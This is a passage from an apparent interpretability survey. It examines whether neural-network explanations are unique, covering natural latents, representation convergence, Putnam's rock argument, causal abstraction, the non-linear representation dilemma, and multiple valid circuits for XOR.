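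McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, defends something close to the strong conclusion. Anyone can write a dataset *E* as the sum of any pattern *A* and a remainder *R*, where *R* is *E* − *A*. There are infinitely many such splits, and scientists use more than one. In measurements of sea level, oceanographers find an ellipsoid about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which they attribute to the earth's rotation. They also find broad hills and valleys due to uneven gravity, with the sea around Iceland some 150 metres higher than around Sri Lanka. On a smaller scale, the Pacific end of the Panama Canal is about 0.2 metres higher than the Atlantic end because of tides, currents, winds and similar causes. McAllister argues that no available criterion, including compression, separates patterns that correspond to something in the world from those that do not, and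 that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

The oceanographers' patterns are good evidence for the weak conclusion but poor evidence for the strong one, because each pattern has its own cause and would change if that cause changed. A pattern drawn from a random number generator also fits the formula *E* = *A* + *R*, but nobody has a reason to expect it in next year's measurements. McAllister rules out assuming in advance which structures the world contains. That restriction is severe with a fixed dataset, but it matters less for a network, where researchers can change an internal value and see whether the pattern predicts the result, a test most arbitrary patterns would fail.

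### Groundless, substrates and Live Theory

Groundless, a community of AI safety researchers, bases its research programme on the idea that most meaningful concepts depend on context and can't be reduced to a single formula. Its standard example is deception, which it says no single formalism can capture. Its members use "substrate" for the layers of context that a system needs to run and that people can usually ignore. A weight is only a number. It computes something because it sits in a particular architecture, which runs in particular software on a particular chip. Someone who interprets the weights relies on all those layers staying the same.

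The group uses this idea to criticise both main styles of safety research. In its view, interpretability has too much context, because its results depend so heavily on particular networks that they may stop holding when developers change the architecture or give the model new tools. The mathematical theory of idealised agents has too little, so people must work out afresh how to apply it to each real system. The group compares this with quicksort and mergesort, two methods of sorting a list. Textbooks give both the same typical running time, proportional to *n* log *n* for *n* items, but the two methods can run at different speeds on a real processor because they fetch data from memory in different orders.

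The proposed remedy is Live Theory. An ordinary theory resembles an email template with a blank for the recipient's name. Groundless points out that AI can now write each recipient a different email from one informal instruction, and proposes something similar for theories. Researchers would write a "theory-prompt" that conveys, for example, an insight about deception, and AI would turn it into a separate formal definition for each setting.

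The group's members admit that parts of this are speculative. The main difficulty is that if the AI produces two definitions of deception from the same prompt and they classify a case differently, somebody has to judge which one kept the original idea. The formal definitions cannot settle that, and the prompt is deliberately informal. The criticism of existing research is more persuasive than the remedy, but it supports only the weak conclusion, because a definition that works in one setting and fails in another is partial but can still be the right one for the first.

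One of the group's worked examples is directly relevant to the strong conclusion. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Some placed the numbers around a circle and added their angles, a method the researchers called the Clock. Others found the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and checked which of 59 slices it fell in, a method they called the Pizza. Both kinds of network gave the right answer every time.

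The group measures the similarity of two systems by dividing the number of behaviours they share by the number that either has. If "behaviour" means the final answers, the Clock and the Pizza have a similarity of 1. If it means the scores each network gives to every possible answer, their similarity is 0. The choice of what to compare therefore determines the result, but once somebody has made that choice, the similarity doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

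### Compression and natural abstractions

People who believe in privileged descriptions often appeal to compression, and the obvious reply is "grue": a description that is short in one language may be long in another. Mathematicians have a partial answer. Let *K*(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that produces the data *x*. For any two general-purpose programming languages *U* and *V*, there is a constant *c* such that, for all data *x*,

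|*K*<sub>U</sub>(*x*) − *K*<sub>V</sub>(*x*)| ≤ *c*

The constant *c* is roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages, and it does not grow with the data. The choice of language is therefore unlikely to matter when one description is millions of bits shorter than another, but when the difference is a few dozen bits, *c* can exceed it, and changing the language may reverse the ranking. Accounts of a single behaviour in a network are often short enough that this could happen.

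Millhouse (2021) proposes moving the requirement of shortness to the interpretation, meaning the translation from a system's physical states into a pattern. On his criterion, a system clearly contains a pattern if a short program can carry out that translation. This rules out some contrived interpretations, such as one that uses a very long table of correspondences to read a game of chess into the weather.

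The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has proposed that the world itself favours some concepts, so that very different minds will tend to arrive at them. He calls these natural abstractions. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives the idea a mathematical form. Take two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. A hidden variable Λ is a natural latent over them if it meets two conditions:

- *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent of each other once one knows Λ.
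- *X*₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is *X*₂ alone.

Two batches of a thousand tosses of the same bent coin come close to meeting both conditions. Either batch gives a fairly precise estimate of the coin's bias, and someone who knows the bias learns nothing more about one batch from seeing the other.

Suppose another observer makes the same predictions about the tosses but explains them with a different hidden variable, *M*, which also makes the two batches independent. Since Λ can be computed from either batch, Λ must be independent of itself given *M*. Only a quantity with no remaining uncertainty is independent of itself, so *M* must determine Λ. The coin's bias can therefore be computed from the second observer's concepts, however strange they are. *Natural Latents* shows that the conditions are sufficient and necessary for a guarantee of this kind.

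This is probably the best argument that some concepts are more than a convenience, but its assumptions still leave room for choice. The two observers have to agree in their predictions, and the guarantee is relative to a division of the world into *X*₁ and *X*₂. With a single toss in each batch there is no natural latent, because one toss gives very little information about the bias. The theorem also does not establish that trained networks represent natural latents. *Natural Latents* offers the intuition that systems which must pass information through a narrow channel will tend to represent them, but this has to be tested by experiment.

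### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known experiments on the subject concern a 2024 hypothesis by Minyoung Huh and colleagues that neural networks' internal representations grow more alike as the networks improve, even when one network learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's theory that visible things are imperfect copies of ideal forms. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the hypothesis, images, text and brain activity are all projections of one underlying reality. If so, whatever makes networks more like each other should also make them more like brains.

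One way to measure the likeness between two networks is to run the same *n* items through both, for example photographs through one and their captions through the other. For each item, researchers find the *k* other items with the most similar activations in each network, then count how many neighbours the two networks share. Other measures compare all the similarities or distances between items at once.

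Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that many of these measures rise with the size of the networks even when there is no relationship between them. Part of the problem is width, the number of values in an activation. If two unrelated networks have widths *d*₁ and *d*₂, one would expect the overall covariance between their activations to be near zero. Under standard assumptions, the expected value of its squared size is instead

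*d*₁*d*₂ / (*n* − 1)

Wider networks look more alike unless researchers also use more items. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to match well by luck.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that photographs no longer matched their captions, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Most of the convergence on global measures then disappeared. The overlap between neighbours remained. Chance had inflated it little, because the overlap expected by chance is only *k*/(*n* − 1), or 1 percent for ten neighbours among 1,001 items. Distances between neighbours did not converge. The researchers therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge on which things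 are near each other.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) noticed that this comparison had changed two things at once. The local measure compared only which items were neighbours, while the global measures also compared numerical similarities. They built a global measure that did not compare these numbers. For each network, they found the shortest set of links joining all the items, then counted the links that two networks shared. This overlap also survived the correction and generally rose as the networks became more capable.

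Then they added a penalty for each shared link whose length differed between the networks:

*w* = exp(−|log *D*₁ − log *D*₂| / τ)

*D*₁ and *D*₂ are the two lengths, rescaled to be comparable, and τ sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10 percent, the link counts for about 0.91 when τ is 1 and for less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01. As the tolerance shrank, the measured similarity fell and the upward trend flattened, both locally and globally. Models therefore seem to converge much more on which items belong together than on how far apart those items are. How much weaker the convergence on distance looks depends on τ, which the researchers had to choose.

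Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain the conflicting results in a similar way. The various criteria for alignment are different points in one lattice, a mathematical ordering in which some criteria are stricter than others and some are not comparable. Two studies that use different criteria can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either having made a mistake.

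The surviving convergence counts against the strong conclusion. If every way of grouping a set of photographs worked equally well, it would be odd for networks with different training to keep treating the same ones as alike. But this agreement does not show that the networks are right, because networks trained on overlapping data may pick up the same errors from it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structure is not enough to establish what, if anything, the structure represents, and suggests looking at how a system uses its representations in tasks. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) moves in that direction by studying networks that predict the results of actions. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus, even among people who accept the convergence, about what the networks are converging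 to.

### Fixing the question first

A position between "one true description" and "no description is privileged" holds that "which description is right?" is an incomplete question. Once someone specifies the variables, the range of inputs, the tolerance for error and the intended use of the answer, which description does best is a matter of fact. This view accepts the original argument's three stated premises but rejects the unstated fourth, because a definite question gives people a way to rank the candidates.

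*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this view to interpretability, advising researchers to begin by stating the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question. One of its examples is a model that refuses harmful requests. A researcher might ask whether the activations at some layer predict refusal, whether changing them alters how often the model refuses, or whether a certain change would have made the model refuse one particular request that it granted. People might loosely phrase all three questions as "is this where the model decides to refuse?", but they can have different answers, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

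The answer may also be coarser than researchers would like, because the available experiments may narrow the possible accounts of a network to a group without picking one out. This can happen with circuits, or with the goals that people infer from an agent's behaviour. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. More kinds of intervention can split the group further. Sometimes two accounts will do equally well by every standard in the question, like the schemes of Brown and Jones, and then the correct verdict is a tie.

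Choosing a description to fit a question moves the arbitrariness to the question, as a critic could object, but people can argue about which question to ask based on what they need the answer for. Suppose a developer correctly identifies the circuit that best reproduces a model's average behaviour on ordinary prompts. An auditor worried about what the model does on one prompt in a million could accept that answer and still have good reason to ask for a different description.

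## When a network counts as implementing an algorithm

Someone who asks whether a network adds numbers by carrying digits assumes there is a fact about which algorithm the network implements. On the simplest account, a system implements an algorithm if its states match the algorithm's steps in order. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that this standard is far too easy to meet, because an ordinary rock meets it for a huge range of algorithms.

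### A rock and a two-state machine

Consider a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. If it starts in A, its first four states are A, B, A, B. Now consider a rock over four minutes. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering it slightly, so Putnam assumed that its complete physical state never repeats. Let *s*₁ stand for all the physical states the rock passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ for those in the second, and so on.

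| Minute | State of the rock | State of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *s*₁ | A |
| 2 | *s*₂ | B |
| 3 | *s*₃ | A |
| 4 | *s*₄ | B |

Putnam defined a new state *a* as "*s*₁ or *s*₃" and a new state *b* as "*s*₂ or *s*₄". The rock then goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, just as the machine goes through A, B, A, B. Over a longer period, and with its states grouped differently, the same rock matches any machine that has finitely many states and takes no input.

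Putnam was attacking the idea that having a mind means running the right program, since a rock that runs every program would then have a mind. The philosopher John Searle made a similar but less detailed claim that, under a suitable interpretation, the wall behind him runs WordStar, an early word processor. He concluded that what a thing computes depends on who describes it. The philosopher Shagrir notes that such claims imply that a human and a rock have the same functional organisation.

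### Transitions that did not happen

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objected that Putnam had matched the rock only to what Chalmers called a trace of the machine, the sequence of states in a single run. A machine's specification also covers what would happen in other circumstances. If the rock implemented the machine, it would move to *b* whenever it was in *a*, however it got there. But if somebody had kicked the rock during the second minute, it might have ended up in a state in neither group. A machine may also have states C and D that a particular run never visits, and Putnam's method gives no reason to think the rock would handle those correctly.

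Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied by defending the weaker claim that every open physical system implements such a trace over a finite period. That claim may matter for theories of consciousness, but it is little help to someone studying a neural network, who usually wants to know what the network would do with inputs nobody has tried.

Chalmers also showed that his own demand was not enough. Suppose the rock contains a reliable clock and a dial (a part that stays in whatever position it is put). Then, for any machine without inputs, the rock's states can be grouped to match all of the machine's transitions, including those that did not happen. Matching a machine with inputs is harder, but a system with a dial and a complete record of its past inputs still implements every machine with the same input-output behaviour. In one of Chalmers's examples, one device outputs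 0 whatever number it receives, while a second works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. With a dial and an input record added, the first device counts as implementing the second.

To fix this, Chalmers required structure inside each state. He defined a combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of components, with the next value of each component depending on the current values of the others. Every component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must be able to vary independently. A system that doesn't run the algorithm can still meet this definition if every region keeps a record of what all the regions contained at each step. But with three components the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer. No physical system could do this, although Chalmers admitted that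 his definition ought to exclude such a system in principle too. He suggested requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but left open how to define "uniform".

Chalmers accepted that one system can implement several computations at once, as a computer does when it runs two programs. This does not make implementation trivial, because most systems do not implement most complex computations.

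### Causal abstraction and a swap by hand

Researchers can test transitions that did not happen much more easily in a neural network than in a rock, because they can put the network into almost any internal state and let it run. Causal abstraction is a theory of what such tests have to show. It treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build their account of implementation on the following condition:

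τ(Run(network after change *i*)) = Run(algorithm after change ω(*i*))

Here τ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. The condition is that changing the network, running it and translating the outcome with τ gives the same result as translating the change with ω and running the changed algorithm.

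Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have used to test abstract thought in children and chimpanzees. It presents two pairs of objects and asks whether the relation within the first pair is the same as within the second. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm sets a variable *P* to 1 if the first two objects match, sets *Q* to 1 if the last two match, and answers "yes" if *P* = *Q*.

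Their small hand-built network does the same task. Its inputs *x*₁ to *x*₄ can each be 0 or 1, and *f* replaces negative numbers with zero. The first layer computes

*h*₁ = *f*(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = *f*(*x*₂ − *x*₁), *h*₃ = *f*(*x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = *f*(*x*₄ − *x*₃)

If *p* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *q* = *h*₃ + *h*₄, the later layers amount to

*y* = *f*(|*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*))

An output of 0 means "yes" and a positive output means "no". Under the proposed translation, *P* is 1 when *h*₁ equals *h*₂, and *Q* is 1 when *h*₃ equals *h*₄. One can test this translation with a swap.

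1. Run the network on the base input 1, 0, 0, 1, in which both pairs differ. The first layer is 1, 0, 0, 1, so *p* and *q* are both 1 and *y* is 0, meaning "yes".
2. Run it on a source input, 1, 1, 0, 0, in which both pairs match. The first layer is 0, 0, 0, 0, and *y* is again 0, meaning "yes".
3. Run the base input again, but take *h*₁ and *h*₂ from the source run. The first layer is now 0, 0, 0, 1, so *p* is 0, *q* is 1 and *y* is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, meaning "no".

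In the algorithm, the same swap takes *P* = 1 from the source and keeps *Q* = 0 from the base, so the answer is also "no". Both original runs gave "yes", so the network could not have passed the test by repeating either answer.

This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention. It differs from ordinary activation patching in that an algorithm predicts the result. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of these swaps, across many pairs of inputs, after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

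This makes Chalmers's demand precise. The swap puts the network into a state that neither input produced, to test whether the right transition follows. The separate groups of neurons for *P* and *Q* serve as his separate physical regions.

Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on this task, no groups of neurons matched *P* and *Q*, but that matching groups appeared after researchers rotated a layer's activations. A simple rotation replaces two neurons' activations with their sum and difference (up to scale). In general, researchers use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that turns an activation *h* into a new list of numbers, *z* = φ(*h*). They swap some entries of *z*, then apply φ in reverse to get an activation the network can use.

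Researchers usually use training to find φ, the map from a network's activations to an algorithm's variables. A method called distributed alignment search adjusts φ until swapping the mapped values between inputs makes the network give the answers that the algorithm predicts. Training φ to match those answers could become a problem if φ is powerful enough to produce them by itself.

### With a free choice of map, any algorithm fits

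Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that an unrestricted φ makes the whole test trivial. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as is true of texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation makes the rest of the network give that answer.
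- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- When nobody intervenes, the network gives the same answers as the algorithm.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that fits in the network and gives the right answers has an alignment map that gives perfect agreement on every swap. A network that adds correctly would therefore count as carrying digits, as using two parallel paths, and as using any other correct method that fits.

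The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer, the usual architecture for these models, almost certainly gives every input its own activations if its weights are random and rounding is ignored. Small networks can fail this condition. The hand-built one does, because its first layer outputs all zeros for both 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0.

The proof builds φ layer by layer, and the main idea takes three steps.

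1. If each activation comes from only one input, then it fixes everything the algorithm would compute for that input.
2. One can therefore give each activation its own code number and define φ so that every entry of *z* identifies the activation. There are more than enough numbers for this, because the activations can be listed and the real numbers can't. Any entry can now stand for any of the algorithm's variables.
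3. A swap puts codes from different runs side by side. Together they determine what the algorithm would answer for that mixture. One can define the reverse of φ to send each new mixture to some unused activation that makes the network give that answer, and there are always enough unused activations.

The map now performs the algorithm's computation, as an enormous lookup table would. The network only has to convert the chosen activation into an answer.

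This is close to the loophole Chalmers found. A network that gives every input its own activation records its inputs, like the device with the input record, and φ copies that record into every component. Chalmers could dismiss such copying because the physical records would outgrow the universe, but a real number has unlimited digits, so the mathematical record doesn't need more components as it gets longer. He also warned that requiring independent parts would no longer constrain much if an arbitrary mapping of the whole system could set each component's value, and an unrestricted φ is such a mapping.

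The theorem also affects the argument that the schoolbook and two-path accounts of addition must compete because they predict different results for the same swap. If each account can use a different φ, the swaps also differ, so the two accounts never predict conflicting results for the same experiment.

### Aligning networks that cannot do the task

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of different strengths. The weakest used the neurons as they were, and the next allowed any rotation of a layer. The strongest were non-linear maps built from reversible neural networks of varying size.

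The first experiment used a small network, with three layers of 16 neurons, on the task of comparing two pairs. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm that computes *P* and *Q* dropped sharply at the third layer, which would normally suggest that the two variables are easiest to find in earlier layers. With a large non-linear map, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer, so this apparent difference between layers disappeared. The strongest maps also reached over 80 percent accuracy on untrained networks with random weights, though the task had only two possible answers.

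The other main experiment used indirect object identification. In a typical prompt, two friends, Juana and Kristi, find a mango, and the text breaks off after "Kristi gave it to". The correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one internal variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. With random weights, models of every size reached 100 percent interchange-intervention accuracy. The two smallest models never learned the task, even after full training, but could be aligned with the algorithm.

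The theorem does not cover these random networks, because they do not solve the task. They are in a way more worrying than the theorem, since the networks had no ability to do the task that the map could have found.

Training did reduce how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to get the task right at around training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers gave nearly perfect alignment at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only as training went on. Alignment with linear maps roughly tracked the model's performance and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained. This suggests that learning the task put the relevant information into a simpler form. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favours linear maps but say that they cannot justify it formally.

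In their most direct test, Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use an algorithm chosen in advance. The task was to answer "true" if the middle of three pairs of objects matched and at least one of the outer pairs did too. A network can compute this by combining the middle pair with each outer pair separately, or by first checking whether either outer pair matches. They trained one network to represent the intermediate steps of the first method in its second layer. At that layer, linear maps gave the first method a perfect score and the other method about 75 percent. When they trained a network on the other method instead, the scores reversed, with about 65 percent for the method it had not learned. Non-linear maps gave both methods nearly perfect scores in both networks. The non-linear maps, though more powerful, were therefore worse at identifying the algorithm in this test.

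Even strong maps did not fit every algorithm. One algorithm proposed for the two-pair task copied the first object into a variable and computed the rest in one step, and the map's accuracy stayed at around 50 percent. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training set from 1.28 million swaps to 1,000, the map could fit more than 99 percent of them, so they suspect the map was too small to memorise the larger set.

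### The non-linear representation dilemma

Researchers may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly if they allow only linear maps, but they can find whatever algorithm they look for if they allow any map. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

Some networks store variables non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store each symbol in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's order of magnitude. They knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although some features of such models need more than one dimension. Researchers who use only linear maps might have missed exceptions, so the lack of known examples is weaker support for the linear restriction than it seems.

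Linear maps can also overfit. In some of Sutter and colleagues' tests, linear alignment scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

### Swaps through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues raised a different problem with linear maps in 2024. They showed that swapping part of an activation can change a network's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, without directly controlling the feature researchers think they have found.

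Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a network receives a number *x*, has three internal neurons with the values *x*, 0 and *x*, and outputs twice the second neuron plus the third. The output is always *x*, and it comes entirely from the third neuron, because the first has no effect on it and the second is always zero. A researcher then uses an alignment map that replaces the first two neurons with their sum and their difference, and swaps only the sum.

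- For the base input 1 the neurons are 1, 0 and 1, so the sum is 1 and the difference is 1.
- For the source input 5 the neurons are 5, 0 and 5, so the sum is 5.
- Putting the source's sum into the base run, with the difference still 1, makes the neurons 3, 2 and 1. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output is now exactly what the source input would have produced, and the same happens for any pair of numbers. But the swap pushed the second neuron to a value it never normally takes and left the neuron that usually carries *x* unchanged. The researcher would get perfect accuracy and wrongly conclude that the sum of the first two neurons carries *x* to the output.

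Wu and colleagues replied that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. The example supports the second point. The sum is a cause if a cause is anything one can use to control the output, but not if a cause has to be part of the route by which the network normally produces its output. Someone who only wants to steer the network could accept the first definition, but monitoring it or removing a dangerous ability requires the second, because setting the first two neurons to zero would leave the output unchanged.

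Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction in their example about refusals. If changing an activation changes how often a model refuses, researchers can conclude that intervening on that activation affects refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

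### Limits on complexity and tests on new inputs

One response to the dilemma is to penalise complex maps. Researchers faced the same problem with powerful probes, and tried measuring how much a probe could memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and preferring probes with short descriptions. Millhouse's requirement of a short translation program has the same purpose, and would exclude the lookup table in the proof. But Sutter and colleagues point out that the debate about probes was never settled. Nobody has a principled rule for deciding how much extra complexity a small gain in accuracy justifies.

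Testing the map on new inputs has produced clearer results. In the main experiment on indirect objects, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, even complex maps failed on the random network, as a map would if it had memorised how to handle "Juana" and "Kristi". On the fully trained network, non-linear maps still gave perfect alignment and linear maps did reasonably well. But the test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that matters. The random networks in the two-pair task scored over 80 percent on swaps that the map had not seen, because those swaps were the same kind of random data.

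Geiger and colleagues defend causal abstraction mainly by appealing to generalisation. They accept the theorem and are still inclined to count any alignment, however contrived, as an implementation in a minimal sense, because it tells people in principle how to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every implementation explains much. A good explanation should also help predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. For example, one would expect a child who solves the two-pair task with shapes and faces by computing *P* and *Q* to solve it with arrows pointing up and down. They cite Huang and colleagues, who found that linear alignments helped predict how models would handle changed versions of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two amounts when the price is in Turkish lira.

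Separating implementation from explanation deals with the theorem but has a serious drawback. Safety researchers who ask whether a model implements a deceptive strategy are not helped by learning that it implements every strategy that would produce the same outputs. The control that Geiger and colleagues point to is less impressive when φ contains the algorithm, since most of the computation then happens outside the network. They note that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding the contrived maps, but this was true of the algorithm that copied the first object and not of most of the others.

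Their emphasis on prediction is more convincing, and it also helps when an algorithm matches a network imperfectly. Suppose a network handles the two-pair task correctly except for one combination of objects. A revised algorithm that includes the mistake would match the network better than the original does. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the original algorithm may still explain more, because it is simpler and because we need it as a comparison to say that the network has mistaken two different objects for the same one.

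Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, regard alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for implementing it, and note that one network can fit many algorithms. They instead test whether two networks work in the same way, which does not require identifying the algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering components that do not affect its behaviour, then check whether the network's internal representations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. They tried this on 600 transformers built to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sorted the list and others looked for duplicates by counting. On a scale where 1 means that the test cannot tell two networks apart, the sorting methods averaged 0.43 when compared with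 each other and 0.01 when compared with the counting methods. But the test measures similarity by how well a linear transformation turns one network's representations into the other's, so two networks running the same algorithm could still look different if one stored its variables non-linearly.

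## Whether the evidence singles out one explanation

Very flexible alignment maps can make one network fit many algorithms, but researchers have also found rival explanations using ordinary tests on networks of only a few neurons. In statistics, where the term comes from, and here, an explanation is identifiable if the evidence and the criteria in use leave only one candidate. For example, someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 10 can't work out either number. A more exact total wouldn't help her, because she needs a different kind of evidence, such as the difference between the numbers.

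### Two formulas for exclusive-or

Exclusive-or, or XOR, is a logical operation that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two formulas for it are:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
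| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formulas always give the same output but reach it through different steps. When both inputs are 1, the first formula produces two 1s along the way and the second produces two 0s. Someone who looked inside a device that computes XOR might therefore be able to tell which formula it uses, as long as its parts matched only one of them.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the evidence singles out one explanation of how a neural network works. Their network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed XOR perfectly and was small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

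One study used both of the usual research strategies. The first is to find a circuit and then work out what it computes. The researchers ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits reproduced XOR without error. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each of those 85 circuits with logic gates that matched the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 valid labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

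The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas of suitable depth for XOR and tested two of them. They searched for groups of neurons that could represent a formula's intermediate values, and scored each mapping by interchange-intervention accuracy, which is measured by swapping internal values between inputs. They found 159 mappings with a perfect score, including some for each of the two formulas, so the test did not show which formula the network used.

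These totals overstate the number of rival algorithms. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. Someone who only wants to know the algorithm can ignore many of these differences. But the two formulas that both passed describe different steps.

### Larger networks and more tasks

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. The researchers could not search the larger networks completely, so the true numbers are higher.

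By contrast, the number of explanations fell as a network was trained on more logic gates at once, from one to four, with no clear change after that. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall because a network that learns more tasks has less spare capacity. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also found more equivalent circuits in wider networks, and more redundant ones when the task was simpler. Large language models have very wide layers and also learn a very large number of tasks, so these results do not show which effect would be larger in them.

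Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It had two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three. They could search only the small final part, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the first part could continue through any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209. This is weak evidence about larger networks, since the part they searched was about as small as the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

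### Queries, admissible explanations and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a statistical framework for such cases. It treats an explanation as a simpler model that people fit to a network in order to answer questions about it. Researchers have to make three choices:

- the queries, meaning the questions that the explanation should answer, and how much weight each one gets
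- the admissible explanations, such as all circuits or all linear probes
- the error measure, which scores how far an explanation's answer is from the network's

The error of an explanation *e* is then an average over the queries *q*:

*L*(*e*) = average of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

The explanation is identifiable if exactly one admissible candidate has the lowest error, ignoring differences the researchers have agreed not to count. Interchange-intervention accuracy fits this scheme. Its queries are swaps of internal values, its admissible explanations are ways of aligning an algorithm with the network, and each wrong prediction counts as one error.

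The framework distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the random seed, the sample of data or the settings, or the researchers ran many tests without correcting for how many they ran.
- Misspecification: even the best admissible explanation fits badly, as a linear one would if the network stored the information non-linearly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
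- A mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, researchers show that a probe can read a concept from the activations, and report that the network computes the concept.

Collecting more data reduces estimation error, but more answers to the same queries won't separate two explanations that agree on every query. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* names underspecification as one of two sources of non-identifiability. Underspecification occurs when the evidence is too limited to choose among the explanations allowed. A powerful probe, for example, can fit the same labels in many ways. The remedy is to allow fewer explanations, perhaps by limiting the probe's complexity.

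The other reason more than one explanation can fit the evidence is overdetermination, in which the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour. Accepting fewer explanations does not help here, because it may force researchers to name one mechanism and overlook the others. They need to test the network more closely, usually through more targeted interventions.

### Two pathways and a missing question

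In a small example from the framework, an input *X* is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, *A* and *B*, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. The output therefore always equals *X*, and either part alone would be enough to produce it.

A circuit keeps some of the network's parts and sets the others to 0. The table compares the possible circuits with the whole network, first without intervention and then with one part forced to 1 while the input is 0.

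| | No intervention | *A* forced to 1, input 0 | *B* forced to 1, input 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | copies *X* | 1 | 1 |
| *A* and *B* | copies *X* | 1 | 1 |
| *A* only | copies *X* | 1 | 0 |
| *B* only | copies *X* | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | always 0 | 0 | 0 |

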